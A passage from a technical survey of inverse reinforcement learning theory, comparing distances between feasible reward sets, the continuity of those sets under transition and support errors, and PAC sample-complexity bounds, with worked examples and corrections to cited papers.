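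where Ê is the average under the estimated transition probabilities. The first term vanishes if the learner identifies a single action of the expert's in each state and attributes no others. For the spurious side the roles reverse, and the term vanishes only if the learner identifies every action the expert plays, which is more demanding. If the expert plays one action per state, the two requirements coincide.

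Ordinary sampling tends to produce spurious rewards. A learner that records the expert's actions correctly never sees an action that the expert doesn't play, but it can easily miss a rare one. If the expert plays a₂ in 1% of visits, there is a 37% chance that it never appears in 100 visits. Mistakes about the expert cause missed rewards mostly in states without any data, where the learner has to guess. The estimator in the 2023 paper by Metelli and colleagues assumes that the expert plays every action equally often in such states, which wrongly forces all the actions there to be equally good.

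### The nearest and the farthest pair

A simpler rule is to take the smallest distance between any true reward and any estimated one. This best-case distance is always zero because both sets contain the zero reward. In the example, it is still zero when constant rewards are left out. Even if the learner estimates that the expert plays only a₂, the true and estimated arcs meet at (1, 1, −2), where a₁ and a₂ tie.

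The opposite rule takes the largest distance between any true reward and any estimated one. This worst-case distance is positive even when the estimate is perfect, because it then equals the diameter of the feasible set, the largest distance between two of its members. With the entrywise difference and rewards between −1 and 1, this distance is 2 for every estimate of every problem, because the constant rewards 1 and −1 both fit every expert.

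The table gives all of these distances for the three-action example.

| Expert plays | Learner believes | Missed side | Spurious side | Hausdorff | Nearest pair | Farthest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | a₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |
| a₁ | a₁ and a₂ | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |
| a₁ and a₂ | a₁ | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |
| a₁ | a₂ | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 |

Only the Hausdorff distance separates the perfect estimate from all the others, but it does not rank the bad estimates. A learner that is completely wrong about the expert's action scores the same 0.87 as one that has only added an action. The two one-sided distances distinguish these cases, which is a good reason to report both.

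Different rules for comparing sets are easy to confuse. Lindner and colleagues derive a bound on the error in each entry of the reward, which shrinks as data accumulate, and state that it holds for any pair of a true reward and an estimated one. Read literally, this means that the distance between the farthest pair shrinks too, which is impossible. Their rewards lie between 0 and a maximum, and both sets always contain the zero reward and the reward that equals the maximum everywhere, so the farthest pair always differs by the maximum. Their theorem on error propagation supports only the weaker claim that every true reward has some estimated reward within the bound.

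### One-sided guarantees

Some uses of the feasible set require avoiding only one kind of error. An estimate used to check whether a hand-written reward could be the expert's must include every feasible reward. When the goal is instead to train an agent on a reward that certainly fits the expert, the estimate must contain only feasible rewards.

For these purposes, Lazzati and colleagues (2024), working with fixed datasets, return two sets, an inner one that lies inside the true feasible set and an outer one that contains it, both with high probability. They call this property inclusion monotonicity. When both inclusions hold, the inner set's spurious side and the outer set's missed side are zero, so any reward from the inner set makes the expert's policy exactly optimal, however little data there is. An ordinary estimate usually neither contains the true set nor lies inside it, so it gives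 no such guarantee.

This requires more samples. One must also measure the distance in the other direction, because the set containing only the zero reward is a perfectly safe inner set, and the set of all rewards is a perfectly safe outer set.

### Fixing a pair of rewards in advance

Metelli and colleagues mentioned the Hausdorff distance in a footnote in 2021, but their formal guarantee used a weaker criterion. It fixes one reward r̄ in the true set, for instance the expert's own, and one reward ř in the estimate, for instance the one that an IRL algorithm selects. Each must have a close counterpart in the other set. The 2023 paper by Metelli and colleagues writes this reference-pair index as

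max { inf over r̂ in R̂ of d(r̄, r̂), inf over r in R of d(r, ř) }.

The Hausdorff distance takes the worst case over r̄ and ř, so a small Hausdorff distance implies a small reference-pair index for any choice of the two. But a small index for one choice doesn't imply a small Hausdorff distance. One example is the learner that wrongly adds a₂ and whose estimate is the single direction (1, 1, −2). This estimate is about 0.05 away from the expert's true reward if that reward is (10, 9, 0), but 0.84 away if it is (10, 0, 9). The demonstration fits both rewards, so the data don't determine which distance applies.

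The weaker criterion may be enough, because the expert has only one reward and the algorithm returns only one, so a user may not care about the rest of either set. A fixed reward also takes less data. Suppose an action leads to each of 100 next states with equal probability and the learner samples it 10,000 times. If V is 1 in a fixed half of these states and −1 in the other half, the estimated average of V is typically off by about 0.008. But if one picks V after seeing the samples, with 1 in the states that came up too often and −1 in the others, the error is about 0.08. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so offsetting this tenfold increase in error takes 100 times as much data, a factor equal to the number of next states. According to Metelli and colleagues, the Hausdorff distance makes this kind of error unavoidable because it implies a worst-case choice of reward,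 and therefore of V.

However, the saving is doubtful for the reward that the algorithm selects. The algorithm uses the data to choose that reward, so the reward's V is not fixed in advance either, and the algorithm could happen to choose a reward for whose V the samples are misleading.

The definition used by Lindner and colleagues requires every reward in each set to have a close counterpart in the other. This is the form of a Hausdorff guarantee, although Metelli and colleagues class it as a reference-pair index. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, found that Lindner and colleagues' proof lacks the step that makes the bound hold for all rewards at once. Adding this step raises the main term of the sample bound from H⁴SA/ε² to H⁴S²A/ε², for S states, A actions and H steps. The reference-pair classification therefore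 fits the result Lindner and colleagues proved better than it fits their definition.

### The zero reward and the value loss

The criterion of Lindner and colleagues has another weakness, which comes from using a version of the value loss as its inner distance. The second half of the criterion, the "precision" condition, requires that every estimated reward have a small loss under some true reward. The zero reward is always in the true set, and every policy has zero loss under it. Every estimated set therefore meets the condition, including the oversized ones they meant it to rule out.

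The same thing happens to the Hausdorff distance with value loss as its inner distance. Its spurious side is always zero, and its missed side falls to zero once the learner knows which actions the expert plays. The estimate then contains the reward that gives 0 for those actions and −1 for all others. An agent trained on this reward behaves like the expert, and the expert is optimal under every reward in the true set, so this one reward has zero value loss against all of them. The guarantee in value loss that follows from one in entrywise difference is correct but weak, because a learner could meet it by copying the expert.

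A distance of this kind does not measure errors about the environment. Zhao and colleagues proved that the criterion of Lindner and colleagues is zero whenever the learner knows the expert's policy, even if the estimated transition probabilities are arbitrarily wrong. Suppose a building has a left door to a garden and a right door to a street. The expert takes the left door, but the learner has the destinations reversed and concludes that the expert may like the street. The criterion is computed by planning in the learner's model, where an agent that wants to reach the street takes the left door, as the expert does, so the loss is zero. In the real building, that agent would take the right door. With the entrywise difference as the inner distance, the Hausdorff distance between the true feasible set and the learner's is 1, the maximum.

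### Comparing rewards generated by the same values and penalties

The Hausdorff distance matches each reward with the closest one in the other set. A true reward may therefore be matched with an estimated reward that comes from a quite different value function and set of penalties. Zhao and colleagues object that the distance measures only the gap between the two sets, not the gap between rewards that come from the same value function and penalties.

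They treat the explicit form of the feasible set as a function, which they call a reward mapping. It takes a value function V and a penalty c for every action, ignores the penalties for actions the expert plays, and returns the resulting feasible reward ℛ(V, c). The learner estimates this function, and the error is

D(ℛ, ℛ̂) = sup over (V, c) of d( ℛ(V, c), ℛ̂(V, c) ).

Each true reward thus has a fixed partner, the estimated reward with the same V and c. V and c range over bounded sets that should be large enough to generate every feasible reward with entries between −1 and 1. (Zhao and colleagues cap the penalties at the number of remaining steps, which is too low by a factor of two. With one step left, the reward (1, −1, 0) has a penalty of 2 for a₂.)

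For any inner distance, the paired distance is at least as large as the Hausdorff distance between the sets that the two mappings generate. This is because the fixed partner is one of the candidates for the closest match, so the closest match can't be farther away. Zhao and colleagues show that the paired distance can be strictly larger, using a contrived inner distance that depends on only one entry of the reward.

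Another of their proofs gives a more natural case. In the true environment every action leads to state 1, in the estimated environment every action leads to state 2, and the expert always plays the first action. Let V be 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere, with no penalties. At the first of two steps, the true mapping returns V(s) − 1 and the estimated mapping returns V(s), so the rewards differ by 1 in every entry. But the action does not affect the next state in either environment, so in both, a reward is feasible exactly when the first action earns at least as much immediate reward as any other. The two feasible sets are therefore identical, and their Hausdorff distance is zero.

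Zhao and colleagues give this example to show that their distance separates problems to which the criterion of Lindner and colleagues assigns zero. The example is not evidence against the Hausdorff distance, since zero is the correct answer for anyone who wants to know which rewards fit the expert. A reward has the same effect on an agent whichever V and c produced it. The paired distance also depends on how the set is generated. If the rewards in this example were generated from the immediate rewards themselves, each reward would be paired with itself and the paired distance would also be zero.

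### What the fixed pairing makes possible

The pairing is more useful when the learner has to give a guarantee for a particular reward. Zhao and colleagues define their inner distance by comparing the values of one policy π under both rewards. At each step, they average the absolute difference over the states that π visits, and the distance is the largest of these averages. It ignores actions that π never takes, so it doesn't limit the value loss by itself. Suppose the true reward is (0.5, 0, 0), the estimate is (0.5, 1, 0), and π is the optimal policy for the true reward, which plays a₁. Then π has the same value under both rewards and the distance is zero, but an agent trained on the estimate plays a₂ and loses 0.5.

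Zhao and colleagues therefore also require the estimated reward to be no higher than its partner in any entry. Suppose this holds for the true reward and its estimate, and the distance between them is at most ε for a policy π that is optimal under the true reward. If an agent follows a policy that is optimal under the estimate, its value under the true reward is at least its value under the estimate, because the true reward is never lower. Its value under the estimate is at least that of π, which is within ε of π's value under the true reward. The agent therefore loses at most ε. This argument uses the same pair of rewards throughout, so a small Hausdorff distance would not be enough.

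Even so, a user can rarely use the pairing directly, because anyone who knew the expert's V and c would already know the expert's reward. An IRL algorithm that picks a reward by some rule may pick a different V and c when the estimated transitions change, and the rewards it returns are then no longer partners. In 2023, Metelli and colleagues listed as an open question how a Hausdorff guarantee relates to guarantees for a reward selected by a specific rule. The paired distance provides an answer only for rules that pick the same V and c in both problems.

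### How much data the paired distance takes

Zhao and colleagues study two ways of collecting data. In the offline setting, the learner receives a fixed dataset of episodes from a behaviour policy, with information about what the expert would do in each visited state. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and the expert's actions by counting, and inserts these estimates into the explicit form. It then subtracts an amount that is large for rarely sampled actions, which keeps the estimated reward below its partner with high probability. In the online setting, the learner chooses its own actions. It explores to find a policy that covers the environment well, collects data with this policy, and then runs the offline algorithm.

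The table shows how the number of episodes grows, omitting constants, logarithmic factors and lower-order terms. C* measures how poorly the dataset covers the states and actions that the evaluated policy visits. It equals 1 when the evaluated policy is the expert's and the expert also supplies the episodes.

| Setting | Policy used to compare values | Enough episodes | Episodes needed in the worst case |
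|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Any one policy that the data cover | H⁴S²C*/ε² | H²SC* min(S, A)/ε² |
| Offline, expert's own episodes | The expert's policy | H³S²/ε² | No separate bound |
| Online | Every policy | H⁴S²A/ε² | H³SA min(S, A)/ε² |

Since the paired distance is never smaller than the Hausdorff distance, the numbers in the third column are also enough for the Hausdorff distance with the same inner distance. The lower bounds in the last column don't carry over, because a weaker requirement may need less data. (Metelli and colleagues have separate bounds for the Hausdorff distance with the entrywise difference.)

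Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. Their offline rate resembles the standard one, apart from a factor for the range of value functions that the guarantee covers, which can be as large as S. Their upper and lower bounds agree in S and A only if there are at least as many actions as states, which is unusual. With 100 states and 4 actions, the bounds differ by a factor of 25, and also by powers of H. If the learner has to infer the expert's actions from samples, a lower-order term also grows as 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest probability the expert gives to any action it takes.

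The online result has a more serious limitation because its theorem requires ε to be at most 1/(H⁹(SA)⁶). With 10 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 10, this limit is about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. The rate describes how the data requirement grows as the error goes to zero, but it gives no useful estimate of the number of episodes needed to reach an error of 0.1.

Lazzati and colleagues object to the offline guarantee because it depends on coverage. They argue that, under partial coverage, it yields rewards that make the expert nearly optimal only if the behaviour policy is close enough to the expert's. Yet anyone who has seen the expert's actions can write down a reward that makes the expert exactly optimal, by giving 0 for those actions and −1 for all others. But such a reward only encodes the expert's behaviour and treats every alternative as equally bad. Zhao and colleagues guarantee accuracy for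 every choice of V and c, including those that rank the alternatives, and part of their coverage requirement is needed for this.

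## When small modelling errors produce large changes in the reward set

A learner's model of an IRL problem is never exactly right, because the learner estimates the transition probabilities from a limited number of samples and may not have seen every action the expert plays. How close the feasible set computed from this slightly wrong model is to the true one depends on the kind of error and on what the learner assumes about the form of the reward.

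### The continuity theorem

In 2023, Metelli and colleagues proved a bound on the Hausdorff distance between the two sets, for rewards between −1 and 1 and with the entrywise difference as the inner distance. The distance is at most

2ρ / (1 + ρ),

where ρ measures the error in the learner's model. To compute ρ, take each state, action and step and add two numbers. The first is the transition error, which is the sum over next states of |p − p̂|, where p is the true probability and p̂ the estimated one. The second, the support term, is 1 if the learner is wrong about whether the expert ever plays the action, and 0 otherwise. Multiply the sum by the number of steps left, including the current one. The largest result is ρ.

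Suppose the horizon is 10 and an action leads to each of two states with probability 0.5, but the learner estimates 0.505 and 0.495. The transition error is 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01. If no transition error is larger and the learner knows which actions the expert takes, then ρ is at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and the distance between the sets is at most 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18.

Since 2ρ/(1 + ρ) is never more than 2ρ, the distance shrinks at least in proportion to ρ. Metelli and colleagues use this property, called Lipschitz continuity, to turn sampling errors into bounds on the number of samples. The bound is informative only when ρ is below 1, because two feasible sets are never more than 1 apart. With a horizon of 100, a transition error of 0.01 at the first step is enough to make the bound uninformative.

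As in the 2021 bound, the proof pairs each true reward r with the reward r̃ that has the same values and penalties in the learner's model. The two rewards differ by at most some ε in each entry.

However, r̃ may lie outside the range from −1 to 1. Metelli and colleagues give an example with two states and ten steps, in which the expert always stays in its current state and earns 0 per step in the first state and 1 per step in the second. The learner's model reverses the destinations, so in the model the expert's action in the first state leads to the second. The second state is worth 9 over the remaining nine steps and the first is worth 0, so the explicit form gives that action a reward of 0 − 9 = −9.

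Dividing r̃ by 1 + ε brings it back into range and keeps it feasible. The difference from the true reward is then

|r − r̃/(1 + ε)| = |(r − r̃) + εr| / (1 + ε) ≤ 2ε/(1 + ε),

because r − r̃ and εr are both at most ε in size. When the learner knows which actions the expert plays, ε is at most ρ, because a transition error changes the expected next value by at most the error times the number of steps that remain. Swapping the true and estimated problems gives the same bound for spurious rewards.

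### Actions that the expert rarely plays

The transition error can be arbitrarily small, but the support term is either 0 or 1. Suppose there is one state, one step and two actions, and the expert plays a₂ one time in a thousand. A learner that has seen only a₁ gets the expert's probabilities almost exactly right. But it wrongly infers that the expert never plays a₂, so ρ = 1 and the bound is 1.

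The actual distance is also 1. The true set contains only rewards with r₁ = r₂, while the learner's set contains every reward with r₁ ≥ r₂, including (1, −1). The reward in the true set nearest to (1, −1) is (0, 0), which is 1 away.

The opposite mistake, in which a recording error shows a₂ once although the expert never plays it, is just as costly.

No fixed number of demonstrations is enough for every expert, because some expert could play a₂ even more rarely. Metelli and colleagues therefore assume a known minimum probability for any action the expert plays at all. They prove that the number of samples needed goes to infinity as this minimum goes to zero.

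In any problem, one mistake about the support makes ρ at least 1, so the theorem's bound is uninformative. Its supporting lemma caps the penalties too low, as Zhao and colleagues do, but this error does not invalidate the theorem. The size of the penalties matters only when the learner makes a mistake about the support, and the bound then holds anyway because it is at least 1.

The jump comes from assuming that the expert is exactly optimal. Under that assumption, an action that the expert takes only once in a thousand choices must be as good as its usual action. Under the maximum-entropy assumption, the same behaviour implies that the rare action is worse by log 999, or about 6.9. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how far behaviour can depart from these and similar models before the error in the inferred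 reward exceeds a given threshold. They conclude that very mild departures can lead to very large errors.

### State-only rewards

Metelli and colleagues also show that continuity can fail when the learner restricts the form of the reward. One common restriction is to state-only rewards, which are the same for every action in a state.

The example has two steps. In the first, action a₁ leads to state s₊ with probability slightly above one half and otherwise to state s₋, while action a₂ leads to each with probability one half. The expert plays a₁. Suppose the true probability of reaching s₊ after a₁ is 0.5025 and the learner estimates it as 0.4975, a transition error of 0.01. The rewards that the expert earns in s₊ and s₋ at the second step are r₊ and r₋.

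First suppose that rewards may depend on the action, and let u be the immediate reward of a₁ minus that of a₂. The expert's choice is optimal if

u + 0.0025 (r₊ − r₋) ≥ 0.

In the learner's model, the condition is

u − 0.0025 (r₊ − r₋) ≥ 0.

One of the true rewards farthest from the learner's set has r₊ = 1 and r₋ = −1, and assigns −0.0025 to a₁ and 0.0025 to a₂. The last two values give u = −0.005, which just satisfies the true condition but misses the learner's by 0.01. Raising the reward for a₁ and lowering the reward for a₂ by 0.005 each is enough to meet the learner's condition. The Hausdorff distance is therefore about 0.005, well below the theorem's bound of 0.039.

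With state-only rewards, a₁ and a₂ have the same immediate reward, so u = 0. The true condition becomes r₊ ≥ r₋ and the learner's becomes r₊ ≤ r₋. The true set includes the reward with r₊ = 1 and r₋ = −1. The nearest reward that satisfies the learner's condition has r₊ = r₋ = 0, so the Hausdorff distance is 1. The distance is still 1 for any smaller error, as long as the true probability is above one half and the learner's estimate is below it.

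(The main text of the paper prints the learner's condition the wrong way round, as r₋ ≤ r₊, which would make the two sets identical. The appendix derives the right condition but tests it with a reward that already satisfies it. The conclusion is nevertheless correct.)

In this example, restricting rewards to depend only on the state also affects how much data the learner needs. Suppose the learner knows the effect of a₂ and samples a₁ 10,000 times. The estimated probability is typically off by about 0.005. If rewards may depend on the action, the distance between the sets is also about 0.005. With state-only rewards, the estimate has about a 31% chance of falling below one half, which makes the distance 1. Otherwise the estimated set is exactly right.

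If a₁ and a₂ have identical effects, the distance stays at 1 however much data the learner has. Every state-only reward is then feasible, but random variation in the data almost always makes one action appear slightly more likely to reach s₊, so the learner excludes about half of the rewards. Identical effects are not unusual. For example, an agent in the corner of a grid stays where it is whichever wall it moves into.

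### Rewards that stay constant over time

Another common restriction is that the reward for an action in a given state is the same at every step. Metelli and colleagues use an example with two steps and two states, s₀ and s₁. From s₀, a₂ leads to each state with probability 0.5, and a₁ stays in s₀ with probability 0.5025, again. The learner estimates this last probability as 0.4975. In s₀, the expert plays a₁ at the first step and a₂ at the second.

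Let y and x be the rewards for a₁ and a₂ in s₀, and let z be the reward in s₁. The second choice implies x ≥ y, since nothing follows it. The first choice is optimal if

y + 0.5025x + 0.4975z ≥ x + 0.5x + 0.5z,

which simplifies to x − y ≤ 0.0025 (x − z). Since x − y can't be negative, s₀ must be at least as rewarding as s₁, meaning that x ≥ z. In other words, the expert accepted an action that pays no more than the alternative, so the reason must be its effect on the next state. The learner has this effect reversed and infers z ≥ x.

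The true set includes x = y = 1 and z = −1. The nearest reward in the learner's set is zero everywhere, so the distance is again 1. Metelli and colleagues report only that it is at least 1/4, because they test a reward with x = 1 and z = 1/2, which is a quarter away from a tie at 3/4. (The reward in their main text does not fit the expert they describe. The one in the appendix does, once the two actions are swapped.)

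If rewards could change over time, the second choice would not constrain the immediate rewards at the first step, so a small change in those rewards could compensate for the transition error.

### A required margin

Some methods require every action the expert does not play to be worse than the expert's choice by at least a margin β, which rules out the zero reward. The example for this restriction extends the two-step problem with s₊ and s₋ so that the agent stays in whichever state it reaches until the end. Suppose there are 101 steps and a₁ leads to s₊ with probability 0.51, but the learner estimates this probability as 0.5.

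In the true problem, the largest possible advantage of a₁ over a₂ is 4. Immediate rewards of 1 and −1 contribute 2, and rewards of 1 in s₊ and −1 in s₋ contribute another 0.01 × 2 × 100 = 2. In the learner's model, a₁ and a₂ have the same effect, so the advantage can come only from immediate rewards and is at most 2. If the method requires a margin of 3 at the first step, some reward functions qualify in the true problem, but the learner's set is empty.

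The printed example needs two corrections. The main text gives the learner's probability as 0.5 − ε and the true probability as 0.5 + ε. With those values the set is not empty, because rewards that favour s₋ give a₁ the same advantage as before. The proof uses 0.5, which works. The formal definition also allows unplayed actions to tie with the expert's, so the zero reward always qualifies and the set is never empty. Continuity still fails under that definition, because the learner's set then contains only rewards that make the actions tie at the first step, and the distance is 1.

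This example is less troubling than the other two because it depends on a very demanding margin. If the expert plays one action per state, a reward of 1 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others gives an advantage of 2, whatever the transition probabilities. For a fixed margin below 2 and a fixed horizon, the distance between the sets therefore goes to zero as the transition error does.

### Room to spare

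All three restrictions fail for the same reason. Suppose that some reward r₀ of the permitted form satisfies all the learner's conditions with at least σ to spare, and that the transition error changes the two sides of any condition by at most κ relative to each other. A true reward r then misses the learner's conditions by at most κ. A weighted average of the two rewards, with weight κ/(κ + σ) on r₀ and the rest on r, satisfies the conditions. No entry of r₀ differs from the corresponding entry of r by more than 2, so the average is within

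2κ / (κ + σ)

of r. If σ stays fixed while κ shrinks, this goes to zero.

When rewards may depend on the action and the step, and the expert plays one action per state, a reward of 1 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others gives σ = 2 in every environment. In the state-only example, no reward satisfies the learner's condition by a margin of more than 0.005, while the transition error can change the condition by 0.01. The formula therefore gives a bound above 1, which is useless. The margin is even smaller in the example with rewards constant over time. The same reasoning explains the support term, because an expert who plays two actions in the same state imposes an equality, which no reward can satisfy with a margin.

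For state-only rewards, the size of a transition error therefore matters less than its ratio to the difference between the actions' effects. If a₁ leads to s₊ 90% of the time and a₂ does so 10% of the time, the estimated reward set still equals the true one after an error of 0.005 in either probability.

### What this means for methods that assume state-only rewards

Many IRL methods, including Ng and Russell's original algorithms, use state-only rewards. Metelli and colleagues argue that if a restricted set is not continuous, a learner can't recover it efficiently by estimating transitions. They call this a limitation of the IRL formulation, not proof that state-only rewards are unlearnable in general. The counterexamples rule out a guarantee that covers every environment, but a learner can still do well where the expert's action and its alternatives have clearly different effects.

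Restrictions also have the benefit of reducing ambiguity. In their work on partial identifiability, Skalse and Abate show that many behavioural models leave too much ambiguity for an inferred reward to transfer reliably to another environment, even if the transition probabilities differ by an arbitrarily small amount. In the coin example, a reward of 100 for heads and −100 for tails is equivalent to no reward when the coin is fair, but it averages 1 with a coin that lands heads 50.5% of the time. This does not contradict the continuity theorem, which covers rewards between −1 and 1 that do not depend on the next state.

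Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the class of rewards can exclude such pairs. This works only if the true reward belongs to the class and the algorithm always returns a member of it. The counterexamples show that a restriction can also make the estimated set unstable if it narrows the true set.

A user can check for this problem by comparing the estimated effects of the expert's action with those of each alternative. If sampling error could explain the difference, the direction of the resulting condition is unreliable. The inner and outer sets of Lazzati and colleagues show this uncertainty. If the data allow any probability between 0.49 and 0.51 of reaching s₊ after a₁, the outer set contains every pair (r₊, r₋), but the inner set contains only pairs with r₊ = r₋.

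Another remedy is to accept a reward if the expert's return comes within a small tolerance of the best achievable. In the two-step example, the expert's return under any state-only reward is at most 0.005 below the best achievable in either model. With a tolerance of 0.01, both sets contain every state-only reward, so the distance between them is zero. The zero reward now satisfies each condition with 0.01 to spare, which restores continuity. But the tolerance also enlarges the true set, which leaves more ambiguity about the expert's reward.

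### Whether another inner distance would help

In the two-step example, the jump remains under most other inner distances. At the last step, optimal Q-values equal the rewards, so a distance based on them is still 1. Weighting differences by visits does not help either, because every policy reaches s₊ or s₋. The disagreement is starker under STARC distances, because the non-constant rewards in the learner's set all rank a₁ and a₂ in the opposite order from those in the true set.

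For the state-only set, an error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities reverses the ordering of policies. This contradicts the presumption in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that similar transition probabilities will give similar optimal policies and a similar ordering of policies. The paper proves that the standard behavioural models do not guarantee exactly the right optimal policies when the learner has the wrong transition probabilities.

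The value loss does remove the jump. An agent trained on r₊ = −1 and r₋ = 1 picks a₂ in the true environment. If the true reward is r₊ = 1 and r₋ = −1, the agent loses only 0.005, because it has little control over which state it reaches.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proves that the distance from any estimated reward to the true feasible set is at most a constant times the expert's largest shortfall from optimal under the estimated rewards. The proof uses Hoffman's error bound, a result about linear inequalities, and the constant depends on the environment. For state-only rewards in the two-step example, the shortfall is 0.005 and the distance is 1, so a constant of this kind would have to be at least 200. It would grow without limit as the effects of a₁ and a₂ became more alike.

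The value loss is therefore a reasonable choice if the agent will stay in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. If the agent later reaches a place with one door to s₊ and another to s₋, it will follow the same recovered reward through the wrong door and lose 2.

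## How many samples the feasible set requires

When rewards may depend on the action and the step, the continuity theorem guarantees that a small error in the transition probabilities causes only a small error in the feasible set. A learner can therefore reach any accuracy by sampling transitions often enough. In 2023, Metelli and colleagues calculated how many samples are enough for one simple algorithm, and how many any algorithm needs in the worst case.

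### The PAC requirement

The learner has a generative model. In each query it names a state, an action and a step, and receives one next state and one action that the expert might take in the named state. This counts as one sample. An algorithm consists of a rule for choosing queries and a rule for stopping. When it stops, it estimates the transition probabilities and the expert's policy by counting, and returns R̂, the feasible set of the estimated problem. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC if, for every IRL problem,

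P( Hausdorff distance between R and R̂ ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner distance between two rewards is their entrywise difference, where rewards lie between −1 and 1. An algorithm that always stops after ten samples may do well on an easy problem, but it isn't PAC, because the guarantee has to hold for the hardest problem too.

Metelli and colleagues first assume that the learner knows the expert's policy, so that only the transition probabilities are uncertain.

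### Two hard problems

The earlier lower bound of Komanduru and Honorio (2021) applied to a learner that has to identify one reward within a finite set. For the whole feasible set, Metelli and colleagues state that every PAC algorithm faces some IRL problem on which its expected number of samples is at least

(1/1024) × (H³SA/ε²) × (½ log(1/δ) + S/5),

for S states, A actions and H steps. The two terms in the last bracket come from different constructions.

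In the first construction, every action in a given state leads to s₊ or s₋ with probability ½ each, except that one action a\*, unknown to the learner, may reach s₊ with probability ½ + ε′. The agent then stays in s₊ or s₋ until the end, so the reward there counts at every remaining step. The expert always plays another action, a₀.

Suppose a reward function gives −1 per step in s₊ and 1 per step in s₋. If a\* is no different from the other actions, a₀ is optimal only if its immediate reward is at least as high as that of a\*. If a\* favours s₊, it leads to a worse future, so a₀ can be optimal even if its immediate reward is lower, by up to 2ε′m when m steps remain after the choice. The two feasible sets are therefore at least ε′m apart, and a learner with error below ε must distinguish the two cases once ε′m reaches 2ε.

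Checking whether an action is the special one is like testing whether a coin is fair. Detecting a bias of ε′ takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε′² tosses. Here ε′ is of order ε/H, so each test takes about H² log(1/δ)/ε² samples. The special action could be any action, in almost any state, at about half of the steps. Testing all of these possibilities multiplies the number of samples by SAH, which gives the log(1/δ) term of the bound.

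In the second construction, a₀ leads to each of N next states with equal probability, where N is about half of S. Every other action tilts this distribution slightly. It reaches next state k with probability

(1 + ε′vₖ)/N,

where vₖ is 1 for half of the next states and −1 for the others. Each tilt is small, but there are very many possible patterns of them. Metelli and colleagues select at least 2^(N/5) patterns, any two of which differ in a fixed fraction of their entries.

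The learner has to identify the right pattern because some feasible reward depends on it. For example, suppose next state k has a reward of −vₖ at every remaining step. The tilted action then leads to a future that is worse by ε′m in total, so a₀'s immediate reward can be ε′m lower. With a different pattern, this reward may no longer fit the expert.

Identifying one of 2^(N/5) patterns takes N/5 bits of information, and each sample provides only about ε′² bits, so the learner needs about N/ε′² samples for each state, action and step. Since N grows with S and ε′ is again of order ε/H, the total is of order H³S²A/ε², which gives the S term.

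The theorem covers horizons of 12 or more, but its proof derives the S term only for horizons of at least 131. The stated constant is also wrong, since it is more than 500 times larger than the last line of the calculation supports. These errors don't affect the order of the bound for long horizons, but they matter when one uses the bound to calculate a number of samples. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) extends the same constructions to discounted problems with additional, weaker experts.

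### Uniform sampling

The matching algorithm, US-IRL, makes no attempt to choose informative queries. In each round it takes one sample from every combination of state, action and step, which costs SAH samples, and updates its estimates of the transition probabilities. Then it calculates a confidence function for every combination,

C = 2√2 × (H − h + 1) × √(β/n),

where h is the step, n is the number of samples of that combination so far, and

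β = log(SAH/δ) + (S − 1) log(e(1 + n/(S − 1))).

It stops when the largest C is at most ε. (The main text of the paper prints an extra 2 under the root. The appendix has the version given here, which agrees with the final bound.)

This works because C is an upper limit on the error. By the continuity theorem, the Hausdorff distance is at most the largest value, over all combinations, of 2(H − h + 1) times the transition error. The transition error is at most √2 times the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. With probability at least 1 − δ, this divergence stays below β/n for all combinations and all rounds at once, so the learner can check after every round whether to stop without weakening the guarantee.

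According to Metelli and colleagues, the algorithm stops after at most

(8H³SA/ε²) × (log(SAH/δ) + (S − 1)C₁)

samples, where C₁ is the logarithm of

e/(S − 1) + 8eH² (log(SAH/δ) + 4e) / ((S − 1)ε²).

This upper bound has the same order as the lower bound, ignoring logarithmic factors, so Lazzati and colleagues describe US-IRL as matching it. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the learner can pool samples from different steps, and H³ becomes H² in both bounds.

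Sampling all steps equally is somewhat wasteful, because errors at late steps matter less. With 12 steps, a learner that stopped sampling each step once that step's confidence function was small enough would need roughly 38% as many samples. The saving approaches a factor of three for long horizons, so it doesn't change the order of growth.

### The bounds in numbers

Take 20 states, 4 actions, 12 steps, an error of at most 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.01. The common factor is

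H³SA/ε² = 1,728 × 80 / 0.01 = 13,824,000.

The lower bound is 13,824,000/1,024 × (2.30 + 4), or about 85,000 samples. For the upper bound, C₁ is 12.8, so the bracketed term is 11.5 + 19 × 12.8, or about 255. Multiplying this by 8 × 13,824,000 gives about 2.8 × 10¹⁰ samples. The upper bound is about 330,000 times the lower bound. The constants in front differ by a factor of 8,192, and the bracketed terms differ by a factor of about 40.

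The true lower bound is less certain than this, because the second construction doesn't work for such a short horizon. It would need a tilt of ε′ = 1.6, which makes some probabilities negative. The first construction does work, with a bias of 0.05. Detecting that bias takes about 161 samples for each of 288 combinations, so the proof supports a lower bound of about 46,000 samples.

The upper bound has a smaller problem, which is that the theorem's logarithmic term is slightly too small. At 28 billion samples, or about 29 million per combination, the confidence function at the first step is still 0.109, so the algorithm continues to about 34 billion samples, or 35 million per combination.

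Much of this cost comes from a cautious bound on the transition error. If the learner fixes the number of samples in advance, it can use an older bound by Weissman and colleagues (2003), which puts the transition error below

√(2(S log 2 + log(SAH/δ))/n)

for all combinations at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. About 2.9 million samples per combination are then enough.

| Bound | Samples |
|---|---|
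| Lower bound as stated | 85,000 |
| Lower bound from the first construction | 46,000 |
| Uniform sampling, upper bound as stated | 28 billion |
| Uniform sampling, by its own stopping rule | 34 billion |
| Uniform sampling, number fixed in advance | 2.8 billion |

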